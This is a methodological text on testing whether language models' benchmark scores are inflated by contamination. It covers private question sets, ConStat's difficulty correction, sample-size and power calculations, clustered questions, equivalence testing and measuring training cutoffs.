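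Even if a published paper calls a benchmark "saturated", the models' accuracy on it still needs checking. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classed 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated, but its index measures whether the top five scores are too close to tell apart. A benchmark on which the top five models all scored 60% would count as saturated and still have 40 points of headroom.

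HLE-Diamond leaves models the most room to improve and is probably the hardest to imitate. New questions at that level need specialist writers, and a pilot needs specialist test-takers. Even on GPQA Diamond, experts with doctorates average 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. MMLU is much easier to write for and is still a reasonable choice for weaker models, which have more room to improve on it. It also still matters to some developers. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* reports that Indian models show their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500 (a set of competition mathematics problems), while the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither.

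### The models to test

The models under test, or target models, should have public scores that people rely on and preferably come from several developers. Their training cutoffs must predate the private questions. Since developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, researchers need to choose a dated version of each one.

A study can also usefully include a model with known inflation as a positive control. If the study finds no gap in the other models, the control provides evidence that it could have found one. Researchers can make such a model by fine-tuning an open model on half of the public questions. The difference between its scores on the two halves gives a separate measure of its inflation. This measure is imperfect because training on one half can also change the score on the other.

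### The raw gap and the adjusted gap

The raw gap mixes inflation with any difference in difficulty. Let T be a model's true accuracy on the public questions, I its inflation, and D the number of points it loses because the private questions are harder. D is negative if they are easier. Leaving chance aside:

public accuracy = T + I

private accuracy = T − D

raw gap = I + D

A raw gap of 9 points could therefore come entirely from inflation, entirely from a difference in difficulty, or from 14 points of inflation on a private set that is 5 points easier. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces the chance error but doesn't separate I from D.

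A reference model can separate them. If its public score contains no inflation, its raw gap equals D. Suppose the target model scores 88% on the public set and 79% on the private set, while a reference model scores 70% and 66%. The raw gaps are 9 and 4 points, so the target's adjusted gap is 9 − 4 = 5 points.

This subtraction assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is unlikely when their accuracies differ. One remedy is to subtract in logits, the scale used for GIM, on which an accuracy p becomes log(p / (1 − p)). The reference model falls from 0.85 logits on the public set to 0.66 on the private set, a difference of 0.18 when calculated from unrounded values. The target scored 1.32 logits on the private set, so without inflation it should score about 1.51 on the public set, which is an accuracy of 81.9%. It scored 88%, so the adjusted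 gap is 6.1 points.

A bigger danger is that the reference model's own score is inflated. If inflation accounts for 3 points of its 4-point drop, the private set is only 1 point harder. Subtracting that 1 point from the target's drop gives 8 points of inflation, but the study has reported 5.

### How ConStat corrects for difficulty

A single reference model shows the effect of difficulty at only one level of accuracy. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) used about 20 reference models to estimate the effect across the whole range. They call a model contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its results on similar questions would predict, whether or not any test question leaked. Contamination in their sense is therefore inflation, and their method estimates an adjusted gap.

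ConStat's calculation starts with the scores of all the reference models on the old and the new questions. It adds an imaginary model that guesses at random, to anchor the lower end. ConStat then sorts the scores on each set separately and pairs them by rank, lowest with lowest. If three models score 50, 54 and 70 on the new questions and 58, 55 and 76 on the old ones, the pairs, with the new score first, are (50, 55), (54, 58) and (70, 76). The first two pairs combine scores from different models. Models with similar ability often swap order by chance, and sorting reduces the effect of such swaps on the result.

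ConStat then draws a smooth curve H through the pairs, which converts a score on the new questions into an expected score on the old ones. The curve is the one that minimises

Σ (oldₖ − H(newₖ))² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx

The first term grows as the curve gets farther from the points, and the second grows as the curve bends more. The constant λ sets their relative weight. ConStat chooses λ by cross-validation, which estimates how well a curve predicts data left out of the fit.

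The estimated inflation is the target's actual score on the old questions minus the score that H predicts. In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% of the new questions right, so H predicts 37% on the old ones. Its actual score on the old ones is 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The raw gap between the model's two scores is only 12 points because the new questions are easier, which accounts for the other 23 points.

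ConStat measures the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws random samples from the reference models and from the questions, allowing repeats, and redoes the calculation for each sample. A 95% lower bound on the inflation is twice the original estimate minus the 95th percentile of the bootstrap estimates. For the first Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the estimate was 8.3 points and the lower bound was 4.5.

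The p-value comes from the same bounds. Raising the confidence level lowers the bound, and the p-value corresponds to the level at which the bound reaches zero. It was 0.15% for Mistral 7B and 0.01% for the model in the illustration. A small p-value means that a model without inflation would rarely produce such a large excess by chance, if the reference models correctly reflect the difference in difficulty.

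To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 70 versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, two small models that are now obsolete. They trained each version on half of one benchmark, in either the original wording or a rewording, and discarded nine versions because of faulty training runs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, and ConStat used these to flag 98% of the remaining 61 versions. The best rival method flagged 71%, even though the team had tuned it on clean questions that an investigator would not normally have. ConStat's estimates also correlated closely with the measured difference between the two halves, with an r² of 0.94.

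But a high r² does not rule out a consistent error. The paper lists ConStat's estimate and the measured difference for 18 models trained on GSM8K, and the estimate is higher for 17 of them. The exception was a Phi-2 model with a measured difference of 6.5 points, for which ConStat estimated 2.3 and did not flag the model. Over all 18, the estimate is 3.6 points too high on average. An error of that size hardly matters when the inflation is 50 points, as it was for some of these models, but it would matter in a search for a gap of 5 points.

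The same experiment supports writing new questions instead of rewording old ones. A Llama 2 model trained on reworded GSM8K questions had a measured score inflation of 50 points. ConStat estimated this inflation at −7 points when it compared the model's GSM8K score with its score on other rewordings, and at 56 points when it used newly generated questions instead.

### Matching difficulty or correcting for it

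Reddy and Karmakar call difficulty matching "essential" and would use a human pilot to establish it. Dekoninck and colleagues consider equal difficulty "a very strong assumption that is rarely true" and would correct for the difference afterwards. They suggest that slight differences between GSM1k and GSM8K may explain some of the gaps on GSM1k. The p-values in the GSM1k paper cannot rule this out, because they account for chance but not for differences in difficulty.

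In simulations by Dekoninck and colleagues, when the old questions were easier than the new ones, a test that compared the two raw scores often flagged models whose scores were not inflated, but ConStat did not. However, the researchers designed each simulation to make some alternative to ConStat fail, so the results are better evidence against the alternatives than for ConStat.

Statistical correction needs reference models whose scores are not inflated, and these are scarce. Reddy and Karmakar flagged at least 66% of the MMLU questions for each of the six models in their masked-guessing test. This is weak evidence of memorisation, but it gives no reason to treat any of the six as uncontaminated.

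Dekoninck and colleagues screened their reference models by testing each against the others. On newly generated questions, they found inflation of 3 to 8 points in four cases, involving Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B Instruct and Llama 3 70B. They removed the Mistral model but kept the other two, although they thought it highly likely that both were contaminated on several benchmarks. They reasoned that inflated reference models only make the test less likely to flag other models. This is a fair defence of a positive result, but a negative result is less reassuring because the test is more likely to miss contamination.

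Phi-2 may be an example. It did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K with both prompts, whereas ConStat found no inflation in its GSM8K score (an estimated −0.3 points). The two studies used different new questions, which could explain the disagreement. Shared inflation could also explain it. ConStat's reference models came largely from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, and many of these also did worse on GSM1k. If they shared Phi-2's inflation, it would have been counted as a difference in difficulty. Testing each reference model against the others cannot reveal inflation that they all share.

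Models trained before a benchmark existed avoid this problem, but most of them are too weak to help, as GPT-2 was in the GSM1k study. On a four-option benchmark, such a model scores about 25% on both sets, however hard the questions are. A leading target model would also score far above all the old models, where there is no data to support the curve.

Even a capable older model may find different questions hard than the target model does. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that reference models need not resemble the target in performance or design, but one of their results suggests caution. When they replaced the generated problems with MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, the estimated effect of contamination on Phi-2's GSM8K score rose from −0.3 to 36 points. They suspect that Phi-2 benefited from writing out its reasoning on GSM8K, which their MathQA test did not allow. The correction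 had made a difference in format look like contamination, although the team warns against taking gaps between different benchmarks too literally.

A similar problem arises in forecasting. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes attempts to predict new models' abilities from their written solutions, using models from the previous half-year as references. The best method cut the error about fivefold in the main test, on models from late 2025 and early 2026, but it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Predicting ability from solutions is a different task from comparing two sets of questions, but both depend on a relationship found in older models still holding for newer ones.

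Matching difficulty through people doesn't require clean models, but it does require test-takers who can answer the questions, and questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Because the two approaches fail for different reasons, a study can combine them by first matching the sets as closely as possible, then using reference models to correct for any remaining difference in difficulty. The smaller that difference, the less a poor reference model can distort the result. If the raw and adjusted gaps still disagree by more than chance would explain, the study should report both and state that the size of the inflation is unresolved.

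The best reference models are those that finished training shortly before the public set appeared, because they are the most capable models that cannot have seen it. This favours recent benchmarks but causes a problem with Humanity's Last Exam, which tested each submitted question on leading models of the time and kept those that the models failed. Those models will do unusually badly on the public questions. Unless the private questions go through the same filter, they will look too easy by comparison, and the correction will exaggerate how much newer models' scores are inflated.

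### What to register in advance

The written plan should fix at least the following:

- the exact version of the public set, and how to draw a sample if the study will not use all of it;
- the dated version of every target and reference model, its reasoning setting and any tools it may use;
- the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the responses are), the limit on response length and the number of attempts. Artificial Analysis, for instance, sets the temperature at 0 for ordinary models and usually 0.6 for reasoning models, and retries a failed connection up to 30 times;
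- the marking method, and the procedure for removing a faulty question from either set;
- which gap is the main result, with the formula for any adjustment;
- the rule for dropping a reference model, and the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

The plan also needs a check for implausible scores. ConStat flagged the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 on GSM8K with a p-value below 0.01%, but that version scored only 6.5%, while the smaller 1.8-billion-parameter version scored 31%. A failure to follow the answer format or a marking error seems a more likely cause of the low score than a real lack of ability, and a significance test cannot correct either problem. The plan could require people to read a sample of responses whenever a model scores far below a smaller version of the same model.

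Refusals can change a score even more. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Anthropic's model, reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the testing company Vals AI sent the questions it refused to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With refusals counted as wrong, the score was 55.56%. The first figure includes Opus 4.8's answers, and the second largely reflects a safety policy. If the private questions touch on restricted subjects more often than the public ones, refusals alone could create a gap between the two scores. The plan should therefore rule out substitute models, choose one way of counting refusals for both sets, and require the refusal rate to be reported for each.

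Finally, the plan has to allow for the number of models. Testing 20 target models at a 5% significance level produces one false alarm on average when no model's score is truly inflated. To limit false alarms when screening reference models, Dekoninck and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged results are false alarms. Researchers interested mainly in one model can instead name it in the plan and treat the others as secondary.

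## How many questions are needed

The number of questions needed depends mainly on the smallest score gap that would matter in practice. With a few hundred questions in a set, chance alone can move a score by several points, so a study of that size will miss small gaps. The formulas for calculating how many questions are needed are decades old, but AI researchers seldom use them. Only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

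### The standard error of a raw gap

Suppose a model has probability p of correctly answering a question drawn at random from all questions of a certain kind. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Accuracy on n independent questions is the average of n such results, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n.

The public and private sets contain different questions, so the chance errors in the two accuracies are independent. Their variances therefore add, even though the raw gap subtracts one accuracy from the other:

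SE(raw gap) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and n₁ are the accuracy and number of questions for the public set, and p₂ and n₂ are those for the private set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for two models that answered different questions.

If a model correctly answers 880 of 1,000 public questions and 80 of 100 private ones, the raw gap is 8 points. The variance is about 0.0001 for the public score and 0.0016 for the private score, and the square root of their sum gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the gap. The private set accounts for 94% of the variance, so running more public questions would barely reduce the standard error.

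A test for inflation should allow for sampling error in the public score even when the model has answered every public question. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it allows for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. The test needs this second kind of accuracy for both the public and the private questions. Otherwise, a model's public score would look inflated if the public questions happened to suit it.

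### The smallest gap a study can detect

At the usual 5% significance level, a raw gap counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies will fall short of that threshold by chance. For 80% of them to reach it, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

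(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

The table applies this to a model with 80% accuracy on both sets. The last column gives the power to detect a true gap of 8 points, the largest that the GSM1k study found.

| Public questions | Private questions | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Power for an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.7 | 15.8 | 29% |
| 200 | 200 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 52% |
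| 500 | 500 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 95% |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 200 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 80% |

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many questions. Public questions require only computing time, so it makes sense to run all of them. However, even an unlimited public set would lower the minimum detectable effect by no more than 29% compared with a public set the same size as the private one.

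The minimum detectable effect also depends on accuracy. With 100 questions in each set, it is about 20 points at 50% accuracy and 8.6 points at 95%. Inflation can add at most 5 points to the score of a model whose true accuracy is 95%, so the study could not detect it. If 80% is the public score and the private score is lower, the table's figures are slightly too low, because variance grows as accuracy approaches 50%. In that case the first row's 15.8 becomes 17.6.

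Reddy and Karmakar's 100 to 200 questions per domain are therefore enough to detect only a very large gap in a single domain. If the domains are MMLU's 57 subjects, the public set has about 246 questions per subject. A study of one subject would then detect an 8-point gap 39% of the time with 100 private questions and 56% with 200.

A pooled estimate can detect much smaller differences. If the 400 to 800 private questions needed for MMLU's four broad categories are pooled and compared with all of MMLU, the minimum detectable effect is 5.7 points with 400 questions and 4.1 with 800, provided the categories have the same weight in both scores. At GSM1k's cost of about $150 per finished problem, those questions would cost $60,000 to $120,000, and questions harder than primary-school arithmetic would probably cost more.

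A small study can miss a real gap or exaggerate it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that when an underpowered study finds a significant effect, it tends to overstate its size. Suppose the true gap is 4 points and the study has 1,000 public and 100 private questions. A raw gap must reach 8.2 points to be significant, so every significant result is at least twice the true value. The study would find a significant gap about 16% of the time, and those gaps would average over 10 points.

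Card and colleagues found this problem in GLUE, a then-popular collection of language tests. Its WNLI test had 147 questions and a minimum detectable effect of about 5.3 points, but papers claiming a new best score on it reported an average improvement of 1.7 points.

They also describe how to estimate power when a design is too complicated for a formula. Researchers write a short program that generates artificial results with a known gap, apply the planned test to them, and repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs in which the test finds a significant gap in the right direction. A study that uses ConStat, for example, could simulate results for both the reference models and the target model.

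### The precision of an adjusted gap

Correcting a raw gap with a reference model adds less noise than it might seem, because both models answer the same questions and some of the noise cancels. For example, if the private set happens to contain unusually hard questions, both models will probably score lower on it.

For two models A and R, the variance of the difference between their results on one question is

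σ_A² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Aσ_R

where σ² is each model's p(1 − p) and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the models are equally accurate and ρ is 0.5, this comes to σ², exactly the variance of one model's result. The adjusted gap then has the same standard error as the raw gap, and the table above applies to both.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for similar models. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually close to the variance of a single model's score. However, Wang plotted only pairs with similar accuracy, and a reference model is often much weaker than the target. If the target scores 88% and the reference model 70%, the standard error of the adjusted gap is 26% larger than that of the target's raw gap even at a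 correlation of 0.5, and 46% larger at 0.3.

Using several reference models more than offsets this if they are strong enough. With five reference models as accurate as the target and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of models, the adjusted gap's standard error is 23% smaller than the raw gap's. The five models' average gap indicates fairly well whether the private set contains unusually hard questions, and subtracting it removes most of the resulting error from the target's gap.

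### Asking each question more than once

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller separates this noise from the variation between questions. His formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models on the same questions is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

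The first bracket is the square of the 2.80 from before, and δ is the difference to detect. ω² measures how much the difference between the two models' chances of success varies from question to question. In this formula, σ_A² and σ_B² measure only the randomness of each model's answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers collected per question. Collecting more answers per question shrinks the last two terms but leaves ω² unchanged.

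In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He makes a small arithmetic error, using ω² = 1/9 when the variances and correlation he assumes give 1/12. The corrected effects are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so the extra answers help slightly more than he reports.

The same error affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the correct number is 727. Both numbers apply only if answers have no randomness. If each question gets one randomly sampled answer and the other assumptions of his 198-question example hold, the formula gives about 3,600 questions.

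Repeating questions improves the precision of a raw gap less, because the two sets contain different questions and the variation between questions doesn't cancel. Wang found that the data closely fit a simple model in which half of the variance p(1 − p) comes from differences between questions and half from randomness in the answers. Under that model, collecting K answers per question multiplies the variance by (1 + 1/K)/2. With 1,000 public and 200 private questions, collecting four answers per question reduces the minimum detectable effect from 8.7 to 6.9 points. Achieving the same precision with one answer per question would take about 364 private questions. Ten answers per question reduce the effect to 6.4 points, and further repetition can't bring it below 6.1.

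Repeating each question and comparing models on the same questions work best together. Wang calculates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 tasks must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the comparison ignores which questions each model got right. Comparing results question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. If the true difference equals one of these thresholds, power is only about 50%, and 80% power requires a difference 43% larger.

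Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise from a model's randomness, but lowering the temperature until the model always gives the same answer turns that noise into fixed differences between questions, which repetition can't reduce. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of getting one true-or-false question right and a 40% chance on another, at a temperature of zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from differences between questions at 0.2.

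### Questions that are related to each other

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for such groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one. On MGSM, a set of 250 arithmetic problems, each given in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the unadjusted one.

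Clusters matter for a private set because writing variations on one idea is much quicker than thinking of a new one. If every cluster has m questions and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in different names and numbers. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws of 100 problems, the score typically varied by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates and by 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates. In the ten-template design, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score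 only 51% of the time.

Weaker correlations can also raise the minimum detectable effect substantially if the clusters are large. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, takes its tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.037 between tasks from the same repository. Suppose a study had 1,000 public questions and 200 private ones, and private questions by the same writer were correlated to the same degree. The minimum detectable effect would rise from 8.7 points to 9.2 if 40 writers contributed five private questions each, and to almost 14 if four writers contributed 50 each.

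Researchers can correct the standard error afterwards, but only if there are enough clusters to estimate how much they differ. Qiu tried a standard correction that resamples whole clusters. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one repository. It is safer to use many writers and source materials from the start, and to treat variants of one question as a single unit in the analysis. For example, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, counts 180 test prompts as 30 units because they consist of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions.

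### Testing several domains at once

A study that tests five domains separately at the 5% level has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if no domain is inflated and the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each domain at 1%. This raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect by 22%, from 8.7 to 10.6 points with 1,000 public and 200 private questions per domain. Applying the correction to all 57 MMLU subjects would raise the minimum detectable effect by 49%.

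Holm's procedure gives the same protection against false alarms as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest of five p-values with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Chandrahas (2026) applied it in *evalci* to published MMLU scores for nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons, although each score came from 14,042 questions. All three would have been significant if tested alone. Comparing the models question by question might have confirmed more of the gaps, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores.

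Showing that one domain is more inflated than another takes still more data. The difference between two domains' gaps has a standard error about 41% larger than that of either gap. With 1,000 public and 200 private questions in each domain, the gaps would have to differ by about 12 points for a study to have 80% power. Finding a significant gap in law but not in history is therefore weak evidence that law is more inflated.

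The pooled gap is usually the better choice for the main result. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how much a prompt's wording affects AI judges, pooled its results because individual samples could be too small to detect an effect of the size they showed, as was the case for 13 of 20 results on one task. An earlier version with three judges had reported no effect on another task, but that conclusion did not hold with 24 judges. Pooling can also hide a large gap in one domain, so a study that has a particular reason to suspect one domain should name it in advance and write more questions for it.

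### Intervals for small sets

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this approximation by simulating thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions.

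The approximation fails most obviously at extreme scores. If a model gets all 30 questions in a small trial right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, runs from about 89% to 100%.

For a difference between two separate sets, they recommend a Bayesian interval and mention Newcombe's as a good alternative. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, updates this for each set using the results, and then simulates the difference. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of the two scores. A third option, the Agresti–Caffo interval, adds one imaginary correct and one imaginary wrong answer to each set before applying the usual formula. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses it because it works better for small samples and proportions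 near 0 or 1.

The choice can decide whether a result is significant. These are the intervals for the earlier example, with 880 of 1,000 public questions and 80 of 100 private ones correct:

| Method | 95% interval for the raw gap of 8 points |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.1 to 16.1 |
| Agresti–Caffo | 0.4 to 16.6 |
| Newcombe | 1.0 to 17.1 |

The Bayesian interval is almost the same as Newcombe's. Only the normal approximation's interval includes zero, so the plan should also name the interval method. All of these intervals are compatible with anything from negligible to very large inflation, and no choice of formula can fix that.

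Bootstrapping, a popular way to avoid formulas, doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and Arawjo advises against them for evaluations with fewer than 100 questions. ConStat's bootstrap bounds therefore warrant some caution if the private set is that small.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

A correctly calculated confidence interval covers only the sources of error in its formula. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how scores vary with the prompt, the temperature and the AI judge. In two applications that used AI judges, on safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding questions makes such intervals more misleading, because they get narrower while the errors from the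 prompt and the judge stay the same.

The problem is much smaller for a benchmark with an answer key. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A prompt that raises or lowers accuracy equally on both sets doesn't change the raw gap between them.

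However, the effect may not be equal. In the GSM1k study, some models' gaps changed by several points with the prompt, and writing more problems would not have resolved that disagreement. Messing's results suggest using a fixed number of model runs on new questions first, then on different prompts once the questions run out. With larger numbers of runs, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt. A private set of 200 questions runs out quickly, so when collecting several answers per question, it would be better to vary the prompt than to repeat it.

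### Showing that a score is not inflated

A non-significant gap does not show that a score is free of inflation, because a small enough study will almost never find a significant gap. To show that any inflation is negligible, researchers must first choose a margin, which is the largest gap they would consider negligible. The standard method is then to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies between minus and plus the margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

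Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an original, performs as well as that original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. He also gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which for a raw gap becomes

n = (1.64 + z)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

where n is the number of questions in each set and m is the margin. He uses z = 0.84 for 80% power. At 80% accuracy and a margin of 3 points, that gives about 2,200 questions per set. But if the true gap is zero, the estimate can stray too far in either direction, and each direction then has a 20% chance of spoiling the result. The power is really 60%. For 80%, z has to be 1.28, which gives about 3,000 questions per set. The lower figure is right for the one-sided claim that a score is inflated by less than 3 points, and that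 is often the only claim anyone wants to make.

At $150 per question, 3,000 private questions would cost $450,000. Using all of MMLU as the public set reduces the number of private questions needed to about 1,700. GSM8K's 1,319 public problems are too few for a model with 80% accuracy. With one answer per problem, their sampling error alone is too large for any number of private questions to give 80% power at a 3-point margin.

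Equivalence is much easier to show with a wider margin, but the conclusion is weaker. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether its two language versions were equivalent within 10 points, and all 12 models in the analysis passed. Four of them still showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for comparing two languages, but a test for inflation that used it could dismiss as negligible a gap as large as any in the GSM1k study.

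Studies with too few questions for an equivalence test can still report how much inflation they might have missed, as Kaplan does for changes in model behaviour. If a study finds 80% accuracy on both 1,000 public and 200 private questions, the 95% interval for the raw gap extends about 6 points either side of zero, which rules out a gap of 10 points but not one of 5.

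## Writing new questions after the training cutoff

The private questions should be ones that the makers of the public benchmark could have written. To approximate this, a team needs an exact description of the public questions and writers who can follow it. The team also has to start writing after every target model's training cutoff, so that the new questions cannot have been in the training data.

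### Describing the public set

The team first draws a random sample of public questions, one for each new question it wants, and records the features that might affect difficulty, mainly topic, format, length, number of options and number of reasoning steps. Counting steps takes judgement, so two people should do it separately and settle any disagreements. Less obvious features also matter, since questions get easier if the correct option is usually the longest or if one of the wrong options is absurd.

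Each topic should make up the same share of the private set as it does of the public benchmark. MMLU has 4,705 humanities questions, for example, and 1,534 of them are on professional law, so a private set of 150 humanities questions should have about 49 on law. Another 895 use the same format, in which the test-taker reads two short scenarios and decides which of them describe a clear moral wrong. About 29 of the private questions should use that format.

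Separate quotas for each feature can miss how features occur together. Law questions are often long descriptions of a case, but authors could meet the quotas for law and length by writing short law questions and long philosophy questions. The simplest remedy is to use each sampled public question as the specification for one new question. If the sampled question is a 120-word contract-law problem that takes three steps, an author writes a new contract-law problem of about 120 words and three steps. The finished set then has the same combinations of features as the sample.

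### Recruiting and briefing the authors

The people who write the new questions should resemble those who wrote the originals. MMLU's questions were written mainly by teachers and exam writers, so new ones should come from similar people rather than people like the students who collected the originals from practice exams and similar material online. Writing school arithmetic questions takes less expertise. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues paid people in the United States $20 to $25 an hour, whereas Patel and colleagues used mathematicians, software engineers and specialists in law, medicine and finance for GIM.

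Each author sees a few public questions as samples of style and level, but not the one their order is based on, because seeing it would encourage imitation. Giving different authors different samples keeps any single question from becoming a pattern for the whole set. Under the GSM1k instructions, authors could not paraphrase the samples or use the same setting twice, so someone who had written a problem about a trip to the grocery store could not write another with that setting. Patel and colleagues required a single standalone question with one verifiable answer that stays true over time. An author could refer to "the 47th US president", for example, but not to "the current president".

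Many drafts will fail review. Only 57% of GSM1k's drafts reached the final set, and at that rate 150 finished questions would require about 262 drafts. If 30 authors share the work, each writes about nine drafts and about five survive, which keeps each author's cluster of questions small. Ordering closer to 300 drafts leaves spare questions for matching difficulty after the pilot.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

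A question written after the training cutoff can't be in the model's training data, though an older question with much the same content might be. Secrecy alone would in principle keep a new question out, whatever its date, but a draft can leak unnoticed through a shared document or a chatbot the author uses. Writing after the cutoff protects the comparison even if a draft leaks, provided that the team knows when training ended.

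A model's true training cutoff is hard to find out. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff mainly to tell users how recent a model's information is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that testers cannot rely on this date and that the true cutoff can be a few months later. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured effective cutoffs for recent models. For each month, they asked a model 200 four-option questions about financial facts that first became public that month. They then looked for the month when its accuracy settled at a lower level. The table compares some of their results with the cutoffs that developers disclose.

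| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Latest training data disclosed | Measured cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | none found | June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 (some data) | June 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some domains) | none found | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
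| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none found | none found | March 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra's measured cutoff is two months later than the stated one, and 97.4% of random resamples of the questions gave the same month. The four-month difference for GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. June was the latest month the method could return for that model, and the middle 90% of resampled dates ran from March to June.

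A measured cutoff can also be too early. Anthropic lists training data up to July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but describes its knowledge as reliable only up to February, which is also when its accuracy fell. The test therefore did not detect the five months of later data. One likely reason is that little text about an event exists in the first months after it, so a model can train on documents from a given month and still answer few questions about that month.

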